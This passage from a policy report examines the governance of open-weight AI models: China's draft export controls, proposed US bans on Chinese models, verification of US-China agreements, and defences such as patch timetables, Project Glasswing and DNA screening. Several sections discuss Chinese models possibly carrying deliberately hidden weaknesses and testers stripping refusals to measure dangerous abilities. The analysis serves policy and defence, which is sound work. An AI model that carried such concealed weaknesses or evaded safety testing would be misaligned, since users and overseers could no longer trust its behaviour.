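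The draft doesn't define how open a release must be to count as open source. 荣 (2026) argues in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that DeepSeek V4 Pro is safely in the public domain, because its full weights are on Hugging Face under a very permissive licence. He expects the published versions of K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max to qualify for the same exclusion, while ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, can't. Because K3's licence restricts large hosts, a strict official might argue that K3 isn't fully open source. That would matter more for future releases with similar licences than for K3, whose weights are already widely distributed.

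In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke concludes that Beijing isn't stopping open releases now but is showing that it could. The automatic licence supports this view. Under the draft, officials would learn of a large release in advance, and they might be able to delay one they disliked by insisting on an ordinary licence. Doing so would do some harm, because open releases have helped Chinese companies win users and recognition around the world.

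### Registration, and what followed the consultation

One part of Announcement 48 took effect at once, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies before making them, including exports that had begun but weren't complete on that date. Each company decides whether its technology is on the list. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that the exporter must give its own identity, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected value.

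A company must register in four situations:

- It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
- It licenses technology from China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner, or whoever controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
- The ministry has specifically asked for registration.

The rule on foreign ownership follows the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. 荣 reports that Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and that Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that the deal was over.

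It isn't clear whether uploading weights to Hugging Face counts as an export that a company must register. An open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, and JT&N gives the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register. ChinaTalk notes that the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. But Akin considers the range of activities covered unsettled. If uploads count, the ministry will learn of a large release in time to ask for tests or a delay. As ChinaTalk describes it, the form has no question about whether the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities, so officials would have to request that information separately.

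The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposals, although the firm may have written it earlier. The licence requirements would become binding only once the catalogue is final, and the ministry could change the criteria or the treatment of open source before then.

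Open releases have continued in the meantime. On 22 October iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, published a model with 293 billion parameters, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026). In late November unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported on an open-weight model from China Telecom with 285 billion parameters. Each is about a seventh of the size that would require a licence, so these releases show only that the draft hasn't led Chinese companies to abandon open weights altogether.

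### The American weight control of 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which dealt mainly with chips but also restricted exports of the weights of US models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

The American and Chinese rules exempt public weights for much the same practical reason. An export licence lets officials examine a particular recipient and refuse a suspicious one, but weights that a developer has posted for everyone have no particular recipient.

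But the two rules treat publication differently. Under the American rule, a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could have published them instead, and the control would no longer have applied. The Chinese draft exempts weights that are already public but requires a licence, even if an automatic one, for a new release. The government would therefore have a formal role at release, the moment that matters most for an open-weight model.

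Export controls are much easier to apply and reverse when a company hosts its model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. By 6 July the department had revoked an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, according to a later issue. Webster mentions export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so both reports probably concern the same order. Anthropic could close foreign accounts and reopen them a few weeks later, which Moonshot can't do for K3.

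### Banning Chinese models in the United States

American politicians have also proposed keeping Chinese models out. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. The No Adversarial AI Act, proposed that June, was narrower and would have stopped federal agencies from using AI from China and a few other countries, with some exceptions. The reported plan of July 2026, which would have barred American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, was between the two in scope.

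A ban would work best on organisations that a government can inspect. Federal agencies can check their own software, and a bank or power company would probably comply because it has auditors and a reputation to protect. American hosting companies could stop serving K3 within days, and Hugging Face could remove the model's page. A hobbyist with a copy of a small Qwen model, or a criminal who rented a server abroad, could ignore the ban with little chance of discovery.

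Whether this is good enough depends on what the ban is for. One worry is that a Chinese model might contain a hidden weakness that its developer, or the Chinese state, could use against an American company. Another is that American businesses might come to depend on models that Beijing could stop supplying. A ban addresses both worries fairly well, because the businesses at risk are the ones most likely to obey it. It does little to stop criminals from using Chinese models to attack Americans, which was Amodei's objection.

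Legislators would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. *中国模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (2026), from 人民日报海外版, the overseas edition of the Communist Party's newspaper, reports that more and more foreign companies are building their own models by training Chinese open-weight ones further. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but Hugging Face's figures also show that most large American open models published in the first seven months of 2026 were modified Chinese ones.

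A ban that covered modified versions would remove many of the models that American developers offer as alternatives. If it didn't cover them, a company could fine-tune K3 for an afternoon, rename it and keep using it, and the new version might still have any weakness hidden in the original. Comparing the weights would often reveal that the model came from K3, but not if the company had distilled K3 rather than fine-tuned it. Lawmakers could instead require companies to test any model in a sensitive system for hidden weaknesses, wherever it came from. That would be fairer to developers who modify models, but nobody can yet guarantee that such tests will find a deliberately concealed weakness.

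An American ban on new downloads of Chinese models would let businesses keep the ones they already use but deprive them of corrected versions. A ban on use would make them rebuild their products around other models. Thorbecke warns that a Chinese cut-off could be devastating for start-ups and research institutions that adopted these models as an alternative to Silicon Valley's. An American ban would leave American start-ups in much the same position.

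### Free speech

A broad ban would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Opponents of a ban can argue that researchers also exchange ideas by publishing weights. The comparison is imperfect because people don't read a set of 2.8 trillion weights to learn what its author was thinking, as programmers can with source code.

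In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who wants to study a Chinese model could claim a similar right to receive it, despite its foreign origin.

The government would probably rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court accepted that the government had good reason to worry about a Chinese-controlled company collecting data on so many Americans. This would help defend a ban on Moonshot's own app or API, whose users send their requests to Moonshot. It would help much less with a copy of K3 on a private server in Ohio, which doesn't need to send Moonshot anything. To ban such copies, the government would have to give a different reason, such as hidden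 weaknesses in the model, and explain why a narrower rule for sensitive systems wouldn't be enough.

Restrictions on federal agencies are much safer legally, because the government can choose the software its own employees use. Limits on commercial hosting are somewhere in between, because they restrict a business service but could also make K3 unavailable to researchers who can't afford their own servers.

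### Supplying domestic alternatives

A government could instead try to make Chinese models less attractive by encouraging developers at home to publish good ones. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has proposed doing this with a safe harbour, which protects a company from some kinds of legal liability if it meets conditions set in advance.

One perverse incentive that Nobel and colleagues identified is that a developer who publishes safety tests creates evidence for future lawsuits. Congress could correct this by offering legal protection only to developers who filtered their training data, tested a maliciously modified version of their model and published the results. Careful developers would then be in a better legal position than careless ones. Businesses would also have a reason to choose the careful developers' models, since they would know more about how those models were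 made.

If its conditions were easy to meet, the safe harbour would mainly stop injured people from suing. A developer that had passed the tests might also have little reason to act when researchers discovered a new danger. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting developers only from claims about risks they couldn't reasonably have found, or by ending the protection if they ignored a serious warning.

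Most American companies may keep their best models closed for commercial reasons rather than because of liability. These models are extremely expensive to train, and companies earn money by charging for access. A safe harbour from liability wouldn't change that, but government money for training, or a promise to buy services based on open models, might.

Better American open models could also make misuse worse. In the example at the start, an American open model that scored 58 on the hacking test would give honest users an alternative without giving criminals anything stronger than the Chinese model they could already download. One that scored 65 would make a stronger hacking tool available to everyone, including criminals. New American open models can avoid adding much risk if they are no more capable in dangerous areas than the best models already public, but such models may not win many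 users away from Chinese developers. To help attract those users, American developers could make their models better at ordinary work, easier to inspect or cheaper to run, without training them specifically for hacking.

### Talks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China can solve the problem alone, so some form of agreement would be valuable. In the explanation of its draft, the Chinese ministry explicitly supports cooperation with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control. In September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Axios, the next exchange was due by November, but that doesn't establish that it took place or that officials discussed open weights, so the dialogue is best treated for now as a plan.

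China is also promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. The ministry promises the organisation's members extra help with technology exports needed for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. This gives countries without strong models of their own a reason to join, and it could give China considerable influence over international standards for open models. The draft would also offer automatic licences for exports involved in setting international standards. But the organisation's standards would bind American developers only if the United States adopted them, and China would likewise have to adopt any standards written in Washington before they applied there.

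A modest agreement between two countries might require developers to test a very capable model, with its refusals removed, before publishing the weights, and to delay the release if the model failed. Both countries would gain if dangerous models stayed private. But open releases attract users, so each government would be tempted to let its own companies publish while the other's held back, and each would want a way to check that the other was complying.

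### Whether open weights make compliance easier to verify

Some supporters of open models argue that an agreement between governments would be easier to verify if developers published their weights, because anyone could examine them. How far this is true depends on what the governments promised.

| Promise | What published weights reveal |
|---|---|
| Publish no model above an agreed size | The exact number of parameters |
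| Publish no model above an agreed level of dangerous ability | At least how dangerous the model can be, if testers try hard enough |
| Filter dangerous subjects out of the training data | How much the model knows about them, but not what the developer removed |
| Train no model above an agreed amount of compute | Very little |
| Keep no stronger model in secret | Nothing |

Anyone can measure a model's size by counting the numbers in its files, but the compute used to train it is much harder to determine. Two models of K3's design, one trained on ten times as much text as the other, would have the same number of weights and differ only in the values of those weights. Testers might guess from the models' performance which one had more training, but better data could produce a similar improvement. To verify the compute, an inspector would need the developer's records or evidence from its data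 centre.

Testing for dangerous abilities is more promising. American and Chinese testers could each take the same published weights, remove the refusals, run the same tests and compare results. Both sides would know they had the same model as everyone else, whereas the operator of a hosted model could show them a weaker version or change the model after they left. They might still disagree, because one team could be better at drawing out a model's abilities, but each could repeat the other's experiment.

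Examining open weights can't reveal a stronger model that a company or an army has kept private. An agreement to limit the most capable systems, whether published or not, would also need inspections of private models.

Even a promise not to publish certain models would be hard to enforce through testing, because foreign testers would find a violation only after the model was released. If American testers discovered that a Chinese developer had published a forbidden model, they could prove the violation but couldn't undo it. Proof might still discourage later violations if the offending government expected sanctions or the end of the agreement.

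Testing before publication would solve this, and openness may make it easier to arrange. A developer that plans to publish its weights in two weeks loses little by letting foreign testers use the model now, whereas a developer such as Anthropic would be exposing its most valuable secret. But if the testers receive the weights and the model fails, a foreign government holds a model that both sides consider too dangerous to publish. The developer could avoid this by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the testers fine-tune and question the model there, but the testers would then have to trust that the developer later published the same version. To let them check, the developer could give them a digital fingerprint of the files before testing, which they could compare with the published weights on the day of release.

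## Defences that do not depend on any provider

A published model can't be recalled if testers discover that it is dangerous, but governments and businesses can still make it less useful to attackers. A hospital that installs security updates quickly and backs up its records is harder to hold to ransom, whichever model the attackers use. Measures like these need no cooperation from a developer, hub or hosting company, and they work equally well against someone running a model on a private machine.

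In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm expected from an AI ability without changing the ability or who has it. They compare it with climate policy, in which countries cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that still happens. By one official estimate, about 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

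### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Release conditions and export controls act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, through avoidance (making dangerous use harder or less attractive), defence (stopping it from succeeding) and remedy (limiting the damage if it does).

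| | Emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets | A cyber attack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Agree with other countries to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Train staff to spot such emails, and let very few people open sensitive files | Use AI to find and repair flaws first |
| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones, to mislead whoever buys them | Give hospitals backup power, and practise restarting the grid |

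The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Suppose criminals attempt a fraud 1,000 times a year, 10 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The total loss is $10 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the loss from each success, the total falls to $1.25 million. If a new open-weight model then doubled the number of attempts, the loss would rise to $2.5 million, still a quarter of the original. This reasoning suits crimes that happen often and do limited damage. It is much less reassuring for an attack that could kill millions of people, because even one success would be too many.

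Societies can be slow to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues point out that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They give three reasons known remedies go unused: people don't know about them, institutions lack the money or skill to apply them, and countries fail to coordinate. With AI, societies may have only months to overcome these problems.

### The adaptation buffer

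In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a frontier model first showing a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During the buffer, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner's argument starts from the falling cost of reproducing any given AI ability. A government can follow the most advanced systems by watching the few companies able to build them, but to keep criminals from getting a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Real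 nuclear controls have been enormously costly, but as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes, they were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Copying a model's weights doesn't require any material that scarce.

Toner still supports limited restrictions to gain time. Developers can gain time by keeping new frontier models private for a while, and researchers can gain more by forecasting a dangerous ability before any model has it.

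### A timetable for fixing software

Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. Defenders may therefore have as little as about 120 days to get access to a new closed model, use it to find a flaw, confirm that the flaw is real and write a patch. Everyone who uses the software also has to install the patch in that time.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found with Claude Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Researchers conventionally publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that is sooner. The timetable below applies these figures to a flaw that a defender finds on day 30 and reports immediately.

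| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A closed model first shows the ability |
| 30 | A defender with early access finds and reports a flaw |
| 44 | The software's maintainers publish a patch |
| 89 | Researchers publish the details |
| 120 | An open-weight model with the same ability appears |

Users have 76 days to install the patch before the open-weight model arrives. A well-run organisation can do this much faster. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US cyber security agency gave federal agencies three days to fix a flaw that attackers were already exploiting in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. But if nobody writes a patch, the 90-day limit runs out on day 120, and criminals can read about the flaw on the same day they get a model that can exploit it.

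Maintainers with a long queue will miss the deadline. Suppose a small project receives ten serious reports on day 30, and its volunteers can handle only one at a time. If each takes two weeks, they finish on day 170, 50 days too late. With a lag of seven months (about 210 days), they would finish 40 days early. Delaying the release of an open-weight model by a few months could therefore give this project enough time to handle all its reports, though it would still not be enough for a project with 20.

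Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, much as models must do in ExploitBench. Some patches don't fix the problem. Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026) reports that Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found that the share of open-source fixes later reported as broken rose about eightfold in 2026. The webmail program Roundcube needed three more fixes by August to close the gaps left by a March patch. Part of the increase may be because more people now check other people's patches.

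Defenders can't count on the full disclosure period either. A later edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that details of serious flaws in PHP and Java, two widely used programming languages, leaked ahead of schedule, in October and November. Oracle released a fix for Java the same afternoon, but organisations then had to replace Java everywhere they ran it, including inside packaged copies of other software, where ordinary scanning tools wouldn't find the flaw.

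### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start on 7 April 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing and offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model (Quartz, 2026).

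About 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic extended it to about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need tools of this kind, so the 200 partners are at most 0.2 percent of the total. That figure understates the programme's reach, because many partners make software that others use. When Microsoft repairs Windows, for example, Windows users outside the programme also benefit.

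Some companies fixed their own software quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total have been rated high or critical in severity.

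Far fewer of the flaws have a known fix. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released by early October. These would cover about 7 percent of the total if each repaired one flaw, but the true share may be higher because a patch can repair several. The partner figures come from only 33 organisations, and outsiders can't check what companies fix quietly in their own products.

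Progress on open-source software is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes its records. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported to them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by 2 November. Only 217 of them were marked as fixed, up from 202 in early September.

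That comparison is too harsh. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard, which shows that maintainers had published fixes for 629 flaws, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of its findings to maintainers. On these figures, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Most of the remaining findings were still waiting for a person to check them, which Anthropic describes as the slowest step.

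Bad reports add to the queue. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, judged six to be minor and left nine undecided. Cornelißen notes that this count relies on a LinkedIn post he couldn't examine. He also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. A volunteer who sorts reports by Claude's rating will therefore spend a lot of time on flaws that could have waited.

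Attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers find. Hackaday reports that about 95,000 flaws entered the main public catalogue in 2026 and that the US cyber security agency listed only around 200 as exploited. VulnCheck found that two of the 442 flaws it credits Anthropic with discovering had been exploited, which it takes as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But people may have fixed the flaws in time, and VulnCheck has its own commercial interest because it sells vulnerability data. Defenders can start by fixing the roughly 200 flaws on the agency's list, but a cheap open-weight model may let criminals exploit many of the others.

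The head start seems to have helped most where a company found flaws in its own product and could pay its own engineers to fix them. It has so far helped open-source projects much less, although the same large companies rely on many of them.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus eventually needs physical materials, which gives defenders a checkpoint that doesn't exist for hacking. Laboratories often order custom DNA, and the companies that make it can screen an order by comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This is what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, and it works regardless of which AI model, if any, helped the customer.

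The American government has tried to use research funding to spread screening. President Biden's executive order on AI included rules on screening, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen robustly, as Goemans and colleagues note. Universities buy a lot of DNA, so this gives suppliers a good commercial reason to screen. But a condition on federal grants doesn't bind someone who spends private money and has little influence over a foreign supplier that sells nothing to American universities.

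If nine out of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker's chance of being refused is lower than 90 percent, because he can look for the tenth. He might also split a sequence among several suppliers so that none of them recognises it, or buy a machine to make the DNA himself. A biological AI model might help him redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles those on a supplier's list.

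A legislature could close the first gap by requiring every supplier in its territory to screen orders from all customers. It could extend the duty to companies that sell DNA-making machines, and suppliers could share information about suspicious orders to catch customers who split an order among several of them. Covering foreign suppliers would still require an agreement between states. Even imperfect screening makes an attack slower and riskier, which probably matters more for a novice than for a trained biologist with a well-equipped laboratory.

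Toner's other examples for biology include stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers them only as illustrations. These measures take very different amounts of time. A government might buy masks within a four-month buffer, but developing a new kind of vaccine can take years, so that work has to start long before any model shows the ability in question.

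That means acting on forecasts that may be wrong. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as close to doing so. The laboratory trial published a year later found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, so her warning may have been early. For defences that take a long time to build, starting too early is better than starting too late. Protective equipment and better outbreak detection would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money wouldn't be wasted.

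### Testing models without the developer's permission

Defenders need to know when a buffer is about to end, and open weights make this easier. A public institute can download a published model and test it on its own computers without asking anyone, as CAISI did with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Testing a hosted model properly usually requires the operator's help, at least to switch off the filters. Bernardi and colleagues report that Britain's institute faced delays in 2024, partly because it was difficult to coordinate with institutes in several countries.

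Defenders can use tests done after a model's release to decide what to fix first, even though such tests come too late to prevent the release. AISI reported on GLM-5.2's hacking skills in July 2026, the month after the model's release. If testers find that a new model is good at exploiting one kind of flaw, a power company can fix such flaws first. If they find that the model still fails against networks with active defenders, paying for monitoring may be worthwhile for a small business.

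Tests of closed models can give defenders earlier warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, one would have completed both between August and November 2026. This estimate helps with planning, but Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, so defenders still need tests of each new open-weight model to know when one has caught up.

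An institute that tests for this purpose should first remove the model's refusals, which CAISI didn't do with GLM-5.2. It should also repeat its tests, since a new scaffold can make an older model more capable. It should test the defences too, for example by building a copy of a typical hospital network, letting the model attack it, and recording whether staff notice and how long they take to restore the records. Britain's institute has begun a programme on societal resilience that covers questions beyond individual models, such as whether AI agents acting on their own could destabilise financial markets.

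### Attacks that favour the attacker

Software defenders can permanently remove a flaw, but there is no comparable fix for a new biological virus. Using the newest models to defend against older ones helps less against a virus than in software, because a model that designs a vaccine in a day can't manufacture or deliver it.

Toner accepts that adaptation might fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption or international conflict, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Barnett thinks governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so containing a finished model would mean monitoring far more machines. He also argues that a state could probably never prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

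Barnett and Toner disagree mainly about whether anyone can hold back a particular AI capability for long. If no one can, the only option is to prepare for it, however inadequate that may be. If someone can, the value of the delay depends on how well defenders could cope without it. They can probably cope fairly well with fraud and most hacking if they start early, but they might not cope with engineered pandemics, so the case for combining adaptation with limits on training and release is much stronger there.

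### Those who adapt last

Large companies adapt first because they have security teams and, in this case, early access to the model. Criminals can then target those who have not yet adapted. In November 2026 an attacker put malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations through Optimizely, a company that tests web pages. The code sent visitors with older iPhones and iPads to tools that attack versions of Apple's software from 2018 to 2023. The attacker presumably expected some visitors to still be using those versions, though Hackaday found the choice odd because they are so old.

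A large number of fixes is harder for some organisations to handle than for others. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November 2026 release, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. For an office whose computers update automatically, 1,100 fixes may be no more work than 100. A factory or water company that has to test every change before installing it could fall months behind. A poorer country might have few people who can do that testing.

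Some measures help these users without requiring much from them. Software companies can make updates automatic and support old devices for longer. Governments can pay open-source maintainers, whose repairs are free for everyone. Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as safer default settings and asking for a second proof of identity at login. A small clinic can adopt these long before it could use a model such as Mythos Preview.

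### Relying on the developers' restraint

Early access for defenders depends on the provider. Glasswing's partners had a head start only because Anthropic decided not to release the model to everyone. If the first developer to reach that level had published its weights the same day, defenders would have had no head start. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking, which no developer could prevent by holding back a release.

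The developer also decides which defenders get access first. Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access. The level with the fewest restrictions is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets them together with the US government. This vetting is a sensible precaution against giving a powerful hacking tool to the wrong people, but it could exclude a power company in a country on bad terms with the United States.

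Governments can expand backups, safer login and DNA screening without waiting for a developer's warning. A law could require developers to give defenders access for a fixed period before any wider release, and let a public body choose the defenders, but like other release conditions, it would bind only developers within the government's reach. Özcan and colleagues want governments to pair open releases with investment in public readiness, and some of that investment would be worthwhile even if no further models were released. It may also be urgent, because in June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027.
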